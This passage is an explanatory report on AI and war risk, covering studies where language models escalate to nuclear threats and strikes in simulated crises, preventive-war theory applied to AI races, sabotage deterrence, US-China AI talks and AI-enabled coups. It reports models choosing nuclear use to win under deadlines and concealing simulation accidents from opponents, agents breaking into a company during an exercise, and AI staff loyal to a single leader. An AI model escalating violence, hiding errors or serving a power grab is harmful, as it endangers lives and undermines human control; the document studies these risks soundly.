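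| 1000 | 1 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

The models were given descriptions of these steps but not the numbers. After each turn, the player who had taken the higher step gained territory, and the gain was larger when the gap between the two steps was larger. A player who got five points ahead won outright. Otherwise, the player with more territory at the end won. Fighting wore down both armies, but civilian deaths did not affect the score.

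### How often the players used nuclear weapons

Payne reports that players used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets on or near a battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95%). In 76% of the games, a player reached the level of strategic threats. The table shows how often each model reached each level in its 14 games.

| | Nuclear warning or more (125+) | "Tactical use" or more (450+) | Strategic threat or more (850+) | All-out war (1000) |
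|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The 95% figure may be somewhat too high. Payne counts every action at level 450 or above as tactical use, but levels 850 and 950 are threats, which a player can make without having fired anything. He notes that this happened three times. If these were three separate games and nobody used a nuclear weapon later in any of them, nuclear weapons went off in 17 games rather than 20, which is still most of the games.

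The models mostly discussed limited nuclear strikes as a practical tool. Payne suggests that they drew the critical line at total annihilation, whereas human leaders since 1945 have drawn it at the first use of any nuclear weapon. One possible reason is that Cold War strategists wrote a great deal about small nuclear weapons as usable, and the models learned from such text. Another is that a program does not fear dying in a nuclear war.

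### Threats that did not work and concessions nobody made

Opponents de-escalated after 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, a category that includes warnings. For actions at level 450 or above, Payne gives 18% in his main text and 14% (4 of 28) in an appendix. He concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred anyone. But he doesn't report how often players de-escalated after conventional attacks, so these rates don't show whether nuclear threats worked better or worse than conventional attacks.

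No model picked any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any of them took was to return all forces to where they had started, which they did 45 times (6.9% of choices). Payne calls this "somewhat alarming" and wonders whether training makes it easier for models to learn escalation than surrender, or whether they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

A simpler explanation is the scoring. Suppose Alpha proposes a ceasefire while Beta shells the border. Beta gains territory because it took the higher step, and Alpha gets nothing because the score doesn't reward saving lives or calming an ally. A human playing to win would probably avoid concessions too. In one game that Claude played against itself, the side that was behind by almost four points threatened enemy cities while the other side made a lesser threat. The side that was behind won because its threat was 500 levels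 higher.

But the scoring can't explain everything, because GPT-5.2 often played as if winning were not its main aim. When it played against itself in a scenario about a dispute that tested alliances, neither side went beyond a nuclear warning in 40 turns, although one was slowly losing territory. Payne attributes this restraint to training in which human raters reward harmless answers, but he admits nobody outside OpenAI can prove it.

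### What deadlines did to GPT-5.2

Nine of the games had no deadline beyond the general limit of 40 turns, while the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Half of those 12 ended well before the deadline because one player won outright. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against the other models without a deadline, but won six of eight with one. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline and two of six with one.

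GPT-5.2 won more because it escalated more. Its average action rose from level 78, roughly a full-scale conventional assault, to level 200, which is beyond moving nuclear weapons forward. It reached level 450 in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. In one game with a deadline, two states competed for mineral deposits, and whoever held more territory after turn 15 would get them all. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that using nuclear weapons was "extremely dangerous" but that the alternative was certain defeat, then chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

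The change in win rate from 0% to 75% is based on 12 games. If the same six wins had been spread at random across those games, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about once in 16 tries. This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak on its own, though the rise in GPT-5.2's level of escalation supports it.

It's also unclear how much of the change was due to the deadline, because the games with deadlines used different scenarios, including an expected nuclear attack and the overthrow of the player's government. The games without deadlines were about alliances and shifts in power. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Running each scenario with and without a time limit would be an easy way to do so. Whatever the cause, a safety test that used only the open-ended games would have misleadingly rated GPT-5.2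 as the most restrained of the three models.

### Accidents and the "choice" of all-out war

The table above shows GPT-5.2 reaching all-out nuclear war in two of its games (14%). Both times, a random accident in the simulation escalated a less extreme action that the model had chosen. Whenever a player chose an action at level 125 or above, the simulation could replace it with one that was one to three rungs higher. The chance of this was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on whether the assessed risk of miscalculation was low, medium or high. The player learned that it was an accident, but the opponent saw only the result.

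In one game, GPT-5.2 picked level 950, a final warning before a strategic strike. Only one level is higher, so any accident at 950 means all-out war. The chance of all-out war was therefore between 5% and 15%.

In the other game, GPT-5.2 picked level 725, which means several tactical nuclear strikes. The rungs above it are 850, 950 and 1000, so only the largest of the three possible accident sizes could lead to all-out war. If the three sizes were equally likely, which Payne doesn't specify, the chance of that was at most 5%. GPT-5.2 had described its plan as "controlled" and limited to military targets in the disputed territory, but the simulation recorded an attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

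GPT-5.2 did not deliberately choose all-out nuclear war. Payne makes this clear in his main text, although several of his footnotes still say that it did. Only Gemini deliberately picked level 1000, all-out nuclear war, and it did so once, on the fourth turn of a game about an expected first strike. The instructions for that game told each player that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that "success requires decisive nuclear action", so picking a nuclear attack was close to following instructions.

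This should not reassure us much about GPT-5.2. Several nuclear strikes on an army would kill many people even without an accident, and a leader who prepares to destroy cities accepts the risk that something will go wrong. The outcome required both the accident and the decision to escalate so far. Payne thinks that training made GPT-5.2 really reluctant to take the last step, since it stopped short even when facing defeat. He may be right, but two games are weak evidence of what it would do in a hundred.

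Accidents happened on 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games. The instructions invited players to consider telling the opponent about an accident, but no model ever did, though a real government might well have. Opponents interpreted the accidents as deliberate aggression.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested models with separate questions instead of a game. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 are about escalation in a crisis, and the rest are about whether a state should build nuclear weapons, stop others from building them or join agreements to limit them.

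In one escalation scenario, an enemy's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a state's nuclear arsenal. The model advises that state and has five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers put real countries into the scenarios and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure, such as a warning that the country's survival was at stake. They gave each of the 9,514 resulting prompts to eight models, five times per model, shuffling the order of the options, and collected about 380,000 answers. The table covers the escalation scenarios.

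| Model | No escalation | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Same answer all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 10% | 0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 20% | 0.8% | 25% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55% | 8% | 0.7% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 58% | 11% | 1.9% | 72% |
| GLM-4.7 | 32% | 22% | 1.0% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 15% | under 0.01% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 9% | 0.7% | 36% |
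| Qwen3-235B | 45% | 15% | 0.9% | 37% |

Every model avoided nuclear use in more than 98% of its answers, but nuclear threats were common. Across all models, the five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of these prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

The country a model was advising affected its recommendations more than added pressure did. Models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. Adding sentences about a threat to survival and a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for only three models, by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM.

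### Why the two studies seem to disagree

In one study, models used nuclear weapons in up to 95% of games, and in the other, they recommended using them in less than 2% of answers. Part of the gap comes from counting games in one study and answers in the other. The players in Payne's 329 turns made 658 choices, about 31 per game. At least 28 of the 658 were at level 450 or above. That count leaves out the last turn of each game, which could add at most 42, so the true share is between 4% and 11%.

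The same arithmetic makes the benchmark's results look less reassuring. The average rate of nuclear use across its eight models is about 0.7%. If a model ran that risk independently at each of 31 choices:

chance of at least one nuclear strike = 1 − (1 − 0.007)^31 ≈ 20%

At Gemini's rate of 1.9%, the chance would be about 45%. Real choices in a crisis aren't independent, since a leader who has refused to use nuclear weapons ten times will probably refuse again. The calculation only illustrates how a tiny rate for one question can lead to a large chance over a whole crisis.

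Both studies tested GPT-5.2, and its results show that counting doesn't explain the whole difference. It recommended nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 of its benchmark answers, yet it went to level 450 or above in every game with a deadline. The set-up must therefore account for much of the gap. The benchmark had no score, no opponent and no earlier moves to retaliate against. It cast the model as an adviser, whereas the game cast it as a leader whose government might fall.

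In both studies, models threatened to destroy cities or use nuclear weapons far more readily than they started an all-out nuclear war, and they differed widely from one another. GPT-5.2 became more likely to pick nuclear options under pressure in both, though the effect was much smaller in the benchmark.

Most of these models are out of date. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have replaced the three models in Payne's tournament, newer versions have overtaken most of those in the benchmark, and the models from 2024 are several generations old. Results for one version may not carry over to the next. In the game about Taiwan, for example, GPT-3.5 was more likely than GPT-4 to fire on Chinese vessels. Newer models could be more or less cautious, and finding out would require running the tests again.

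### What the games imply about real deaths

The simulated wars killed nobody, and three problems make it hard to estimate real deaths from them. The first is that the instructions pushed players towards force. Besides rewarding the higher step, Payne told whichever model led Beta that its leader was unpredictable and had a high tolerance for risk. In the story about the overthrow of the government, he added that "all options must be considered". He answers that the models played both sides and kept their own styles, and that the same story led to very different games depending on who was playing. This shows that the instructions didn't determine everything, but not how often the models would have used nuclear weapons under neutral instructions.

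No people played Payne's game. Payne calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but those standards come from real crises, such as the Cuban missile crisis, not from a game scored by territory. People who know that a crisis is imaginary might use nuclear weapons freely too. Some older evidence suggests that machines differ from people. According to a study by Emery that Lamparth and colleagues cite, early American military wargames became more "rational" and involved more use of nuclear weapons when computer models replaced the human players. But those programs worked quite differently from language models. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark has no human answers for comparison either. The best test would be to put human experts through Payne's game, with the same stories, deadlines and accidents.

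Payne also raises the possibility that people are less restrained than history suggests. Nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years, and every crisis between great powers in that time ended without anyone using them, perhaps partly through luck. If so, people may be closer to the models in their willingness to use nuclear weapons than the record implies.

The remaining obstacle, and the most important, is that no state is known to have given a language model the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Payne writes that nobody proposes it. Jensen and colleagues cite a fact sheet by the Arms Control Association, an American research group, which reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The seven are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan; the other two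 are Israel and North Korea. Outsiders have little means of checking these policy statements. In 2023, members of the US Congress introduced a bill to require human oversight of American nuclear launches.

While these commitments hold, a war cannot start the way it did in the games, where a model's answer turned directly into an attack. The results are therefore best read as a reason not to give models the authority to launch one, and they don't show how likely a nuclear war is.

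### Models as advisers

A model can influence a nuclear launch even when humans control it. Rivera and colleagues consider models that advise people safer, and more likely to be used, than models that act on their own. But they warn that officials overwhelmed with information may come to carry out a model's proposals with little thought, which would in effect leave the model in charge. Accounts of the strike in Minab suggest that this kind of automation bias already appears in conventional targeting.

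Militaries use language models, though not for nuclear decisions. In 2023, the US Department of Defense tested five models on military planning in a simulated conflict. Jensen and colleagues cite a March 2026 Washington Post report that described Anthropic's Claude as central to the American campaign in Iran.

A language model's advice could affect a nuclear decision long before the decision reached a president. A junior officer might ask a model to summarise intelligence about an enemy's missiles, and another might ask it to draft a list of responses. The president would choose freely from the list, but she might never hear of an option that the model left out. A model that proposes nuclear threats in 15% of cases might also put one on the list, which would make her more likely to consider it. The model could influence her in these ways without anyone breaking a promise of human control.

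Inconsistent answers also create a risk. An official who wants to threaten an enemy with nuclear weapons could ask a model the same question several times and pass on the answer she likes, and a colleague who saw only that answer could not know about the others. When asked the same escalation question five times, DeepSeek gave both nuclear and non-nuclear advice in 42% of cases.

Advice from a model could also prevent a war. In the game about Taiwan, the models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. A model can remind an exhausted adviser of an option that everyone else has forgotten, and it has no career to protect. Rivera and colleagues note the argument that models decide less emotionally than people, but leave open whether this is an advantage. Payne points out that fear helped restrain both leaders during the Cuban missile crisis.

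None of the four studies measured whether a model's advice changes what officials decide. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of officers the same imaginary crisis and letting only one group consult a model. Comparing the groups' decisions would show the effect of the advice, just as the persuasion experiments measured the effect of a chatbot, although the officers would still know that the crisis was imaginary.

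## How a race for AI could lead states to war

AI could help start a crisis between governments by making one country's armed forces far stronger than its rival's within a few years. The stronger country could promise not to exploit its advantage, but there is no world police force to enforce that promise. A rival that could win a war today but expects to lose one in five years may therefore decide to fight now. A war started for this reason is called a preventive war.

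### A bargain that nobody can enforce

The political scientist Fearon (1995) asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why governments fight wars that harm both sides so much. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which Strongland and Weakville both know that Strongland would win a war between them 80% of the time. Both would be better off if Strongland got about 80% of whatever they are quarrelling over without a war.

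Fearon found two main reasons why rational governments might miss such a deal. They keep secrets about their strength and resolve, and each gains by bluffing. They also can't commit to keeping a deal once they are strong enough to demand a better one. The LessWrong essay applies both reasons to a race for superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work) and treats the inability to commit as the greater danger.

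In Fearon's model of preventive war, states A and B divide something worth 1 in each period. A period could be any length, but a year is convenient. Each year A demands a share, and B either accepts or fights. Whoever wins a war settles the matter for ever. A would win with probability p1 this year and p2 in every later year. War costs B an amount c, and both states value next year's gains at a fraction d of this year's. B attacks this year if:

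d × p2 − p1 > c × (1 − d)²

The left side is large when A is about to become much stronger, and the right side is large when war is costly for B. Suppose A and B are evenly matched now (p1 = 0.5), with d = 0.9 and c = 0.5. At that discount rate, owning the whole prize forever is worth 10, so war costs B a twentieth of that value.

| | A's chance of winning rises to 0.9 | A's chance rises to 0.55 |
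|---|---|---|
| d × p2 − p1 | 0.31 | −0.005 |
| c × (1 − d)² | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| B's payoff from attacking now | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| B's best possible payoff from waiting | 1.45 | 4.6 |
| What B does | Attacks | Waits |

Attacking now gives B a 50% chance of a prize worth 10, minus the 0.5 lost by fighting, for an expected payoff of 4.5. If B waits, the most A can offer is all of this year's benefit from the prize, worth 1. From next year on, A's chance of winning a war will be 90%, so A will demand 95% of the prize. B will accept, because fighting would then get it no more than the remaining 5%. That 5% a year adds only 0.45, so waiting gives B at most 1.45.

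A would like to avoid this war too. If it could commit to splitting the prize equally forever, both states would do better than by fighting, and B would get 5 rather than 4.5. But everyone knows that A would break the promise next year. Fearon stresses that B attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept from a stronger A, not because it fears an invasion.

### The assumptions that produce the war

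In this example, B attacks if A's chance of winning is going to rise above about 0.56. This threshold, which looks alarmingly low, depends on several assumptions.

The most important factor is how quickly AI changes armies, which matters more than how much it changes them in the end. Suppose A's chance of winning a war still rises from 0.5 to 0.9, but by four percentage points a year over ten years. Then B never attacks. In the first year A can keep the peace by taking only 19% of the prize, although the two are evenly matched, and it can keep giving B enough to prevent an attack as it grows stronger. A preventive war requires power to shift faster than the rising state can compensate its rival.

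The cost of war is also very low in the example. Because A can't demand more than the whole prize, B attacks only if war would cost it less than 4, meaning four years of everything in dispute, even if B is about to lose nearly all its bargaining power. According to the formula, with p2 = 0.9, B would attack even at a cost of 30, but the formula fails at such costs because it doesn't include the limit on A's demand. For almost any dispute, a nuclear war would cost B more than four years of everything in dispute.

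The winner also settles the matter permanently, whereas an air strike on a rival's data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI, would not. The rival's engineers would probably still know how to build the system, and the rival could build new data centres, perhaps underground. The attacker would gain a few years but make an enemy of the rival.

Finally, the example assumes that both states know how strong A will be, but real leaders would be guessing. Suppose B thinks A's chance of winning may jump to 0.9 and will otherwise stay at 0.5. At a war cost of 0.5, B attacks if it thinks the jump is more than about 15% likely. At a cost of 3, the threshold is about 44%. Doubt therefore restrains a leader who thinks war would be terrible much more than one who expects a quick victory. *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, from the American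 research organisation RAND, similarly says that uncertainty could strengthen the pressure for preventive action or discourage leaders from taking great risks.

Fearon's historical example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. Russia might have liked to promise never to use its new strength against Austria's interests in the Balkans, but nobody would have believed it. Even so, Fearon thinks it is hard to argue that this problem alone caused the First World War, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Fear of a stronger Russia made them more willing to risk war. If a race for AI ever led to war, it would probably also be only one of the causes, with a dispute over somewhere like Taiwan as the trigger.

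Fearon also describes a remedy, which is for the rising state to hand over some of the sources of its new strength. European powers that gained territory, for example, sometimes allowed their rivals compensating gains. For AI, this might mean sharing chips or giving a rival access to the best models.

### A lead large enough to dominate everyone

Writers who fear the worst expect a much larger shift than one from 0.5 to 0.55. They use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of it. Under "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its enemies without disrupting nuclear deterrence, perhaps with a cyberweapon that destroyed a country's critical infrastructure all at once. Under a "strategic monopoly", it could also cancel out their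 nuclear weapons, by finding every submarine and mobile launcher or by shooting down every missile.

A state might also gain such a lead through economic growth, without conquering anybody. If AI can do the work of skilled employees, a country can add workers by installing chips. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's power to depend on how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run that AI. To illustrate with invented growth rates, suppose two economies are the same size and one grows by 3% a year while the other, with AI doing most of the work, grows by 25%. After ten years, the second is about seven times as large. It could outspend its rival on weapons, use its money to win over the rival's allies, and threaten to cut off goods that nobody else makes.

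The country losing the AI race would have a motive for war even if it never expected an invasion. Fearon makes this point about the Gulf War. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, he writes, but if it had dominated the oil market, it could have bargained much harder with the Americans, who relied on oil.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states threaten to sabotage any AI project that might give one country control over all the others, so that no government starts one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Rivals would first spy on the project and secretly corrupt its training runs. If that failed, they would launch open cyberattacks, and as a last resort they would bomb the data centres.

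In Fearon's terms, successful sabotage keeps a state's later chance of winning a war (p2) close to its current chance (p1), and it does much less damage than a war. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI projects are so easy to sabotage that something like mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already exists. To keep it stable, they want states to tell each other clearly how they would escalate, make data centres more transparent to rivals, and build them far from cities.

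*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents for sabotage: the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's attempt to build a bomb, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's programme. These are not very reassuring, because North Korea got nuclear weapons anyway and the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in 2026. None of the three targets could have retaliated with nuclear strikes on the scale that the United States or China could, so the precedents are weak evidence of how those two would react to sabotage.

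### Seeing too little, and striking too soon

The threat of sabotage can deter a secret AI project only if the rival would notice the project in time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that stability requires both sides to have enough visibility into each other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them. Satellites can photograph a nuclear programme's uranium plants, but an AI project looks much the same from above whether it is training a customer service chatbot or a model that designs weapons, and a breakthrough might consist of a few pages of code.

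Spies would also raise false alarms. If one in twenty large AI projects were a bid for dominance, and an intelligence agency flagged 90% of these bids but also 10% of the harmless projects, it would flag 45 real bids and 95 harmless projects out of every 1,000. If states sabotaged every flagged project, about two in three acts of sabotage would hit a harmless one. These numbers are invented, but the problem will arise whenever real bids are rare.

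In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays published by RAND, the contributors disagree about how to deal with this uncertainty. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone else is to AGI, so a faster, more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the problem, because it makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. In Fearon's model, a faster race would also make power shift faster, which supports Brundage's view unless the race also became more transparent.

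Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that a government's decision to attack depends on what its leaders believe about AI. They may attack if they wrongly believe that a rival is about to neutralise their nuclear weapons. Consulting language models might not calm them, since the models readily made nuclear threats in the simulated crises.

Sabotage may also be difficult to deter. Countries normally discourage attacks by threatening to retaliate, but Mueller notes that a state can hide its role in a cyberattack or an assassination far more easily than in a bombing raid. The prospect of retaliation in kind might not deter a country that is losing the race, since it could be willing to sacrifice its own weaker AI industry to destroy a stronger one.

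Another objection, raised in *Against racing to AGI*, is that if companies protect their projects so well that cyberattacks and other covert sabotage stop working, deterrence will depend only on the threat of ballistic missiles. A government that could no longer slow its rival with a computer virus would have to choose between bombing that rival and accepting defeat.

Few people work in a data centre, so a missile strike on one might kill fewer people than the strike on the school in Minab did. But the government whose territory was hit would be under great pressure to respond, and neither side could be sure where the exchange would stop. The large death toll would come from a war that followed the strike.

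Some critics therefore want to avoid threats altogether. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. RAND researchers have proposed AGI Rideout, a strategy in which the United States would protect its AI industry against attack and prepare to counter its rivals' new weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. A country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to bomb the rival's laboratories. But if its own defenses become too strong for its rivals to overcome, those rivals may suspect that it is preparing its own bid for dominance.

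### Slow armies

Sceptics first argue that AI will change armies too slowly to cause a preventive war. In his 2025 essay for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even if an AI system invented a brilliant way to make drone swarms work, people would still have to build the factories, settle thousands of small design questions, and get the armed forces to reorganise around the new weapon, while officers and companies with different interests argued over each decision. Mueller similarly expects major economies and armed forces to take more than a few years to adopt AGI widely.

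If they are right, a rival's strength will grow by more like four points a year than forty at once, and the model predicts bargaining. But the argument is weaker for cyberweapons, which don't need factories. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, explains that cyberattacks have mostly achieved less strategically than expected, chiefly because they needed scarce human experts, and that AI will ease that shortage. Fearon accepts that a sudden, one-sided lead in cyberwar could greatly help an ordinary military campaign in the short run, though he doesn't know whether such a lead is realistic.

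### Why nuclear deterrence may survive

Fearon's main argument is that AI won't free anyone from the fear of nuclear retaliation. A disarming first strike would have to find and destroy every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden warhead at nearly the same time, and no attacker could rehearse it. Suppose, for illustration, that the enemy has 200 separate weapons to destroy and each attack succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others:

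chance of destroying all 200 = 0.99^200 ≈ 13%

To raise that chance to 90%, each attack would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time. The defender could make this harder by using decoys or by placing its launchers at random, since no intelligence can predict random positions without the relevant information. A perfect missile shield wouldn't make the attacker safe, because a desperate state could smuggle warheads into its cities.

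Nuclear weapons also make economic dominance less frightening. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of America's population, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard for anyone to invade. Fearon concludes that a country enriched by AI couldn't use its wealth to conquer a nuclear-armed rival, and that the panic about who gets AGI first is excessive.

Nuclear deterrence also protects the country in the lead, which people debating decisive advantage tend to overlook. A laggard that bombed American or Chinese data centres would be attacking a nuclear power, and the cost of war, c, could become enormous. That probably makes an open preventive war between the United States and China less likely than the theory alone suggests.

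But it leaves several kinds of war possible. Many countries have no nuclear weapons and no ally certain to use them on their behalf, and Fearon expects AI to help armies take territory from such countries. He also warns that leaders who think their deterrent is weakening may build more weapons and put them on riskier alert, and that in a crisis each side may fear that the other is about to strike. So he thinks nuclear powers are very unlikely to start a war with a planned first strike, but he doesn't rule out war between them. He worries most that AGI might help individuals and small groups make biological weapons, which would kill people even without rivalry between states.

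Burdette and Demelash reach a similar overall verdict in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, which followed their working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but find that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. That fits Fearon's model, since a state with a monopoly has the most to lose when others catch up and could fight with an advantage until then.

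Even if war is unlikely, its expected harm could be large compared with other harms. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a war that killed 10 million people would amount to 10,000 expected deaths. But nobody has a reliable way to estimate that chance. The model describes the conditions under which a rational government would fight, and a small change in its assumptions about speed or cost switches the result from certain war to certain peace.

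### A race that stays economic

China and the United States may also compete hard over AI without fighting. According to RAND (2026), their rivalry resembles a pentathlon, and one of the five races is to adopt AI throughout the economy. A country can lose one race and do well in another. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, steal or copy what it can, and then use the technology more effectively. Bombing the companies whose research it planned to copy would be counterproductive. The Chinese government might also doubt that the White House could control a privately built AGI.

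The behaviour of both governments in 2026 mostly supports this view. Days before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, and China threatened countermeasures (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Both sides were using trade policy, which causes losses of money and jobs but seldom deaths. They were also still talking, and Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

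This is weak evidence about the future, though, because neither country is known to be close to a decisive advantage, and under the theory, a state strikes only when it thinks its rival is about to get one. Chip restrictions could also worsen the problem, since they are meant to keep China behind, which is the opposite of the compensation Fearon describes.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

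In 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must remain in control of decisions to fire nuclear weapons, but the two countries cooperated little further on AI for more than a year, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue between their governments, which the Americans call the Super Intelligence Dialogue. At their Washington summit in September, they agreed to hold talks in November on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

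The AI incident channel that the US and China are planning could help with the false alarms that make sabotage dangerous. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety exercise. If similar agents broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might take it for an American attack, and a phone call could stop them from retaliating. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes the analyst Paul Triolo, who thinks both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share.

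The channel would do much less about preventive war. A hotline can clear up a misunderstanding, but the war in Fearon's model happens between governments that understand each other perfectly. To remove the motive for such a war, each country would need a way to check that the other was not seeking dominance. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That exchange would not by itself let either country inspect the other's laboratories.

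After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it is an American official's summary, and the Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer version, in which Xi called for both countries to keep AI under human control. Humans also approved every target at Minab, so the promise wouldn't rule out the sort of mistake planners made there.

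Trump used the same trip to oppose global rules that he said could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, suggested to a panel that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. He argued that cooperation is harder because the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

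### Calls from the laboratories to slow down

Some heads of AI companies have called for a slower race. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first proposal on its own. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the pace needed managing and pledged to match that commitment, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

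A slower race would help in Fearon's model because it would give a rising state time to compensate its rival and an anxious state time to learn whether its fears were justified. But American companies face a version of the same commitment problem. If they slow down and Chinese companies don't, the United States loses part of its lead, and neither government can easily verify that the other's companies have kept a promise to wait. Evaluators inside the companies could eventually help with verification if each country trusted the other's evaluators. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, found in a series of game models that risks that threaten both players, such as losing control of an AI or letting it spread to others, could create conditions for cooperation. For that to happen, governments would have to believe in those risks at least as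 strongly as in the advantage of finishing first.

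## How AI could help a small group seize power, and who might die

The theory of preventive war treats each state as a single player, but some people within a state might turn AI systems built for a race with a foreign rival against their own country. A general, a president or the head of an AI company could try it. If their country also had a decisive strategic advantage, they might end up dominating the rest of the world.

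Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could make coups much easier, even in established democracies, where they have been rare. The argument is about AI more capable than any system today, which would surpass top human experts at tasks such as hacking, planning and designing weapons, and could run robots able to replace soldiers.

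### The people a coup needs

A few battalions have sometimes been enough to take over a country, as long as other forces didn't intervene. Plotters therefore need some people to act and many more to stay out of the way. Soldiers have to drive the tanks, officials have to process the new government's orders, and workers have to keep the power stations running. Any of them can refuse, go on strike or warn the existing government beforehand.

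The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed partly because members of the security forces refused to attack. Eight senior officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB security service, confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in the parliament building with a crowd of supporters outside. The plotters wanted to storm it, but members of the KGB's Alpha unit, who would have led the assault, refused, and other commanders stalled. The coup collapsed on its third day. Three young men had died in a clash with armoured vehicles, but an assault on the building could have killed hundreds.

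An officer's refusal to obey orders doesn't always save people. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese government removed him, the army entered the city anyway, and soldiers killed at least several hundred people. A ruler can replace one general more easily than a whole unit that refuses orders.

People can also betray a plot before it starts. Suppose 200 people have to know about a coup in advance, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others:

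chance that nobody reports it = 0.98^200 ≈ 2%

Suppose each person who knows about a plot has a 2% chance of exposing it. If AI does most of the work and only five people have to know, the plot has about a 90% chance of staying secret. The 2% is invented, but the example shows why a smaller conspiracy is much safer for the plotters.

### AI staff loyal to one leader

The most straightforward danger is that a leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only him. Forethought's researchers don't expect this to happen by default, since courts, journalists and legislators would want military AI to follow the law. They worry that a leader might push for systems loyal to him anyway, and that a war or an arms race might leave little time to object.

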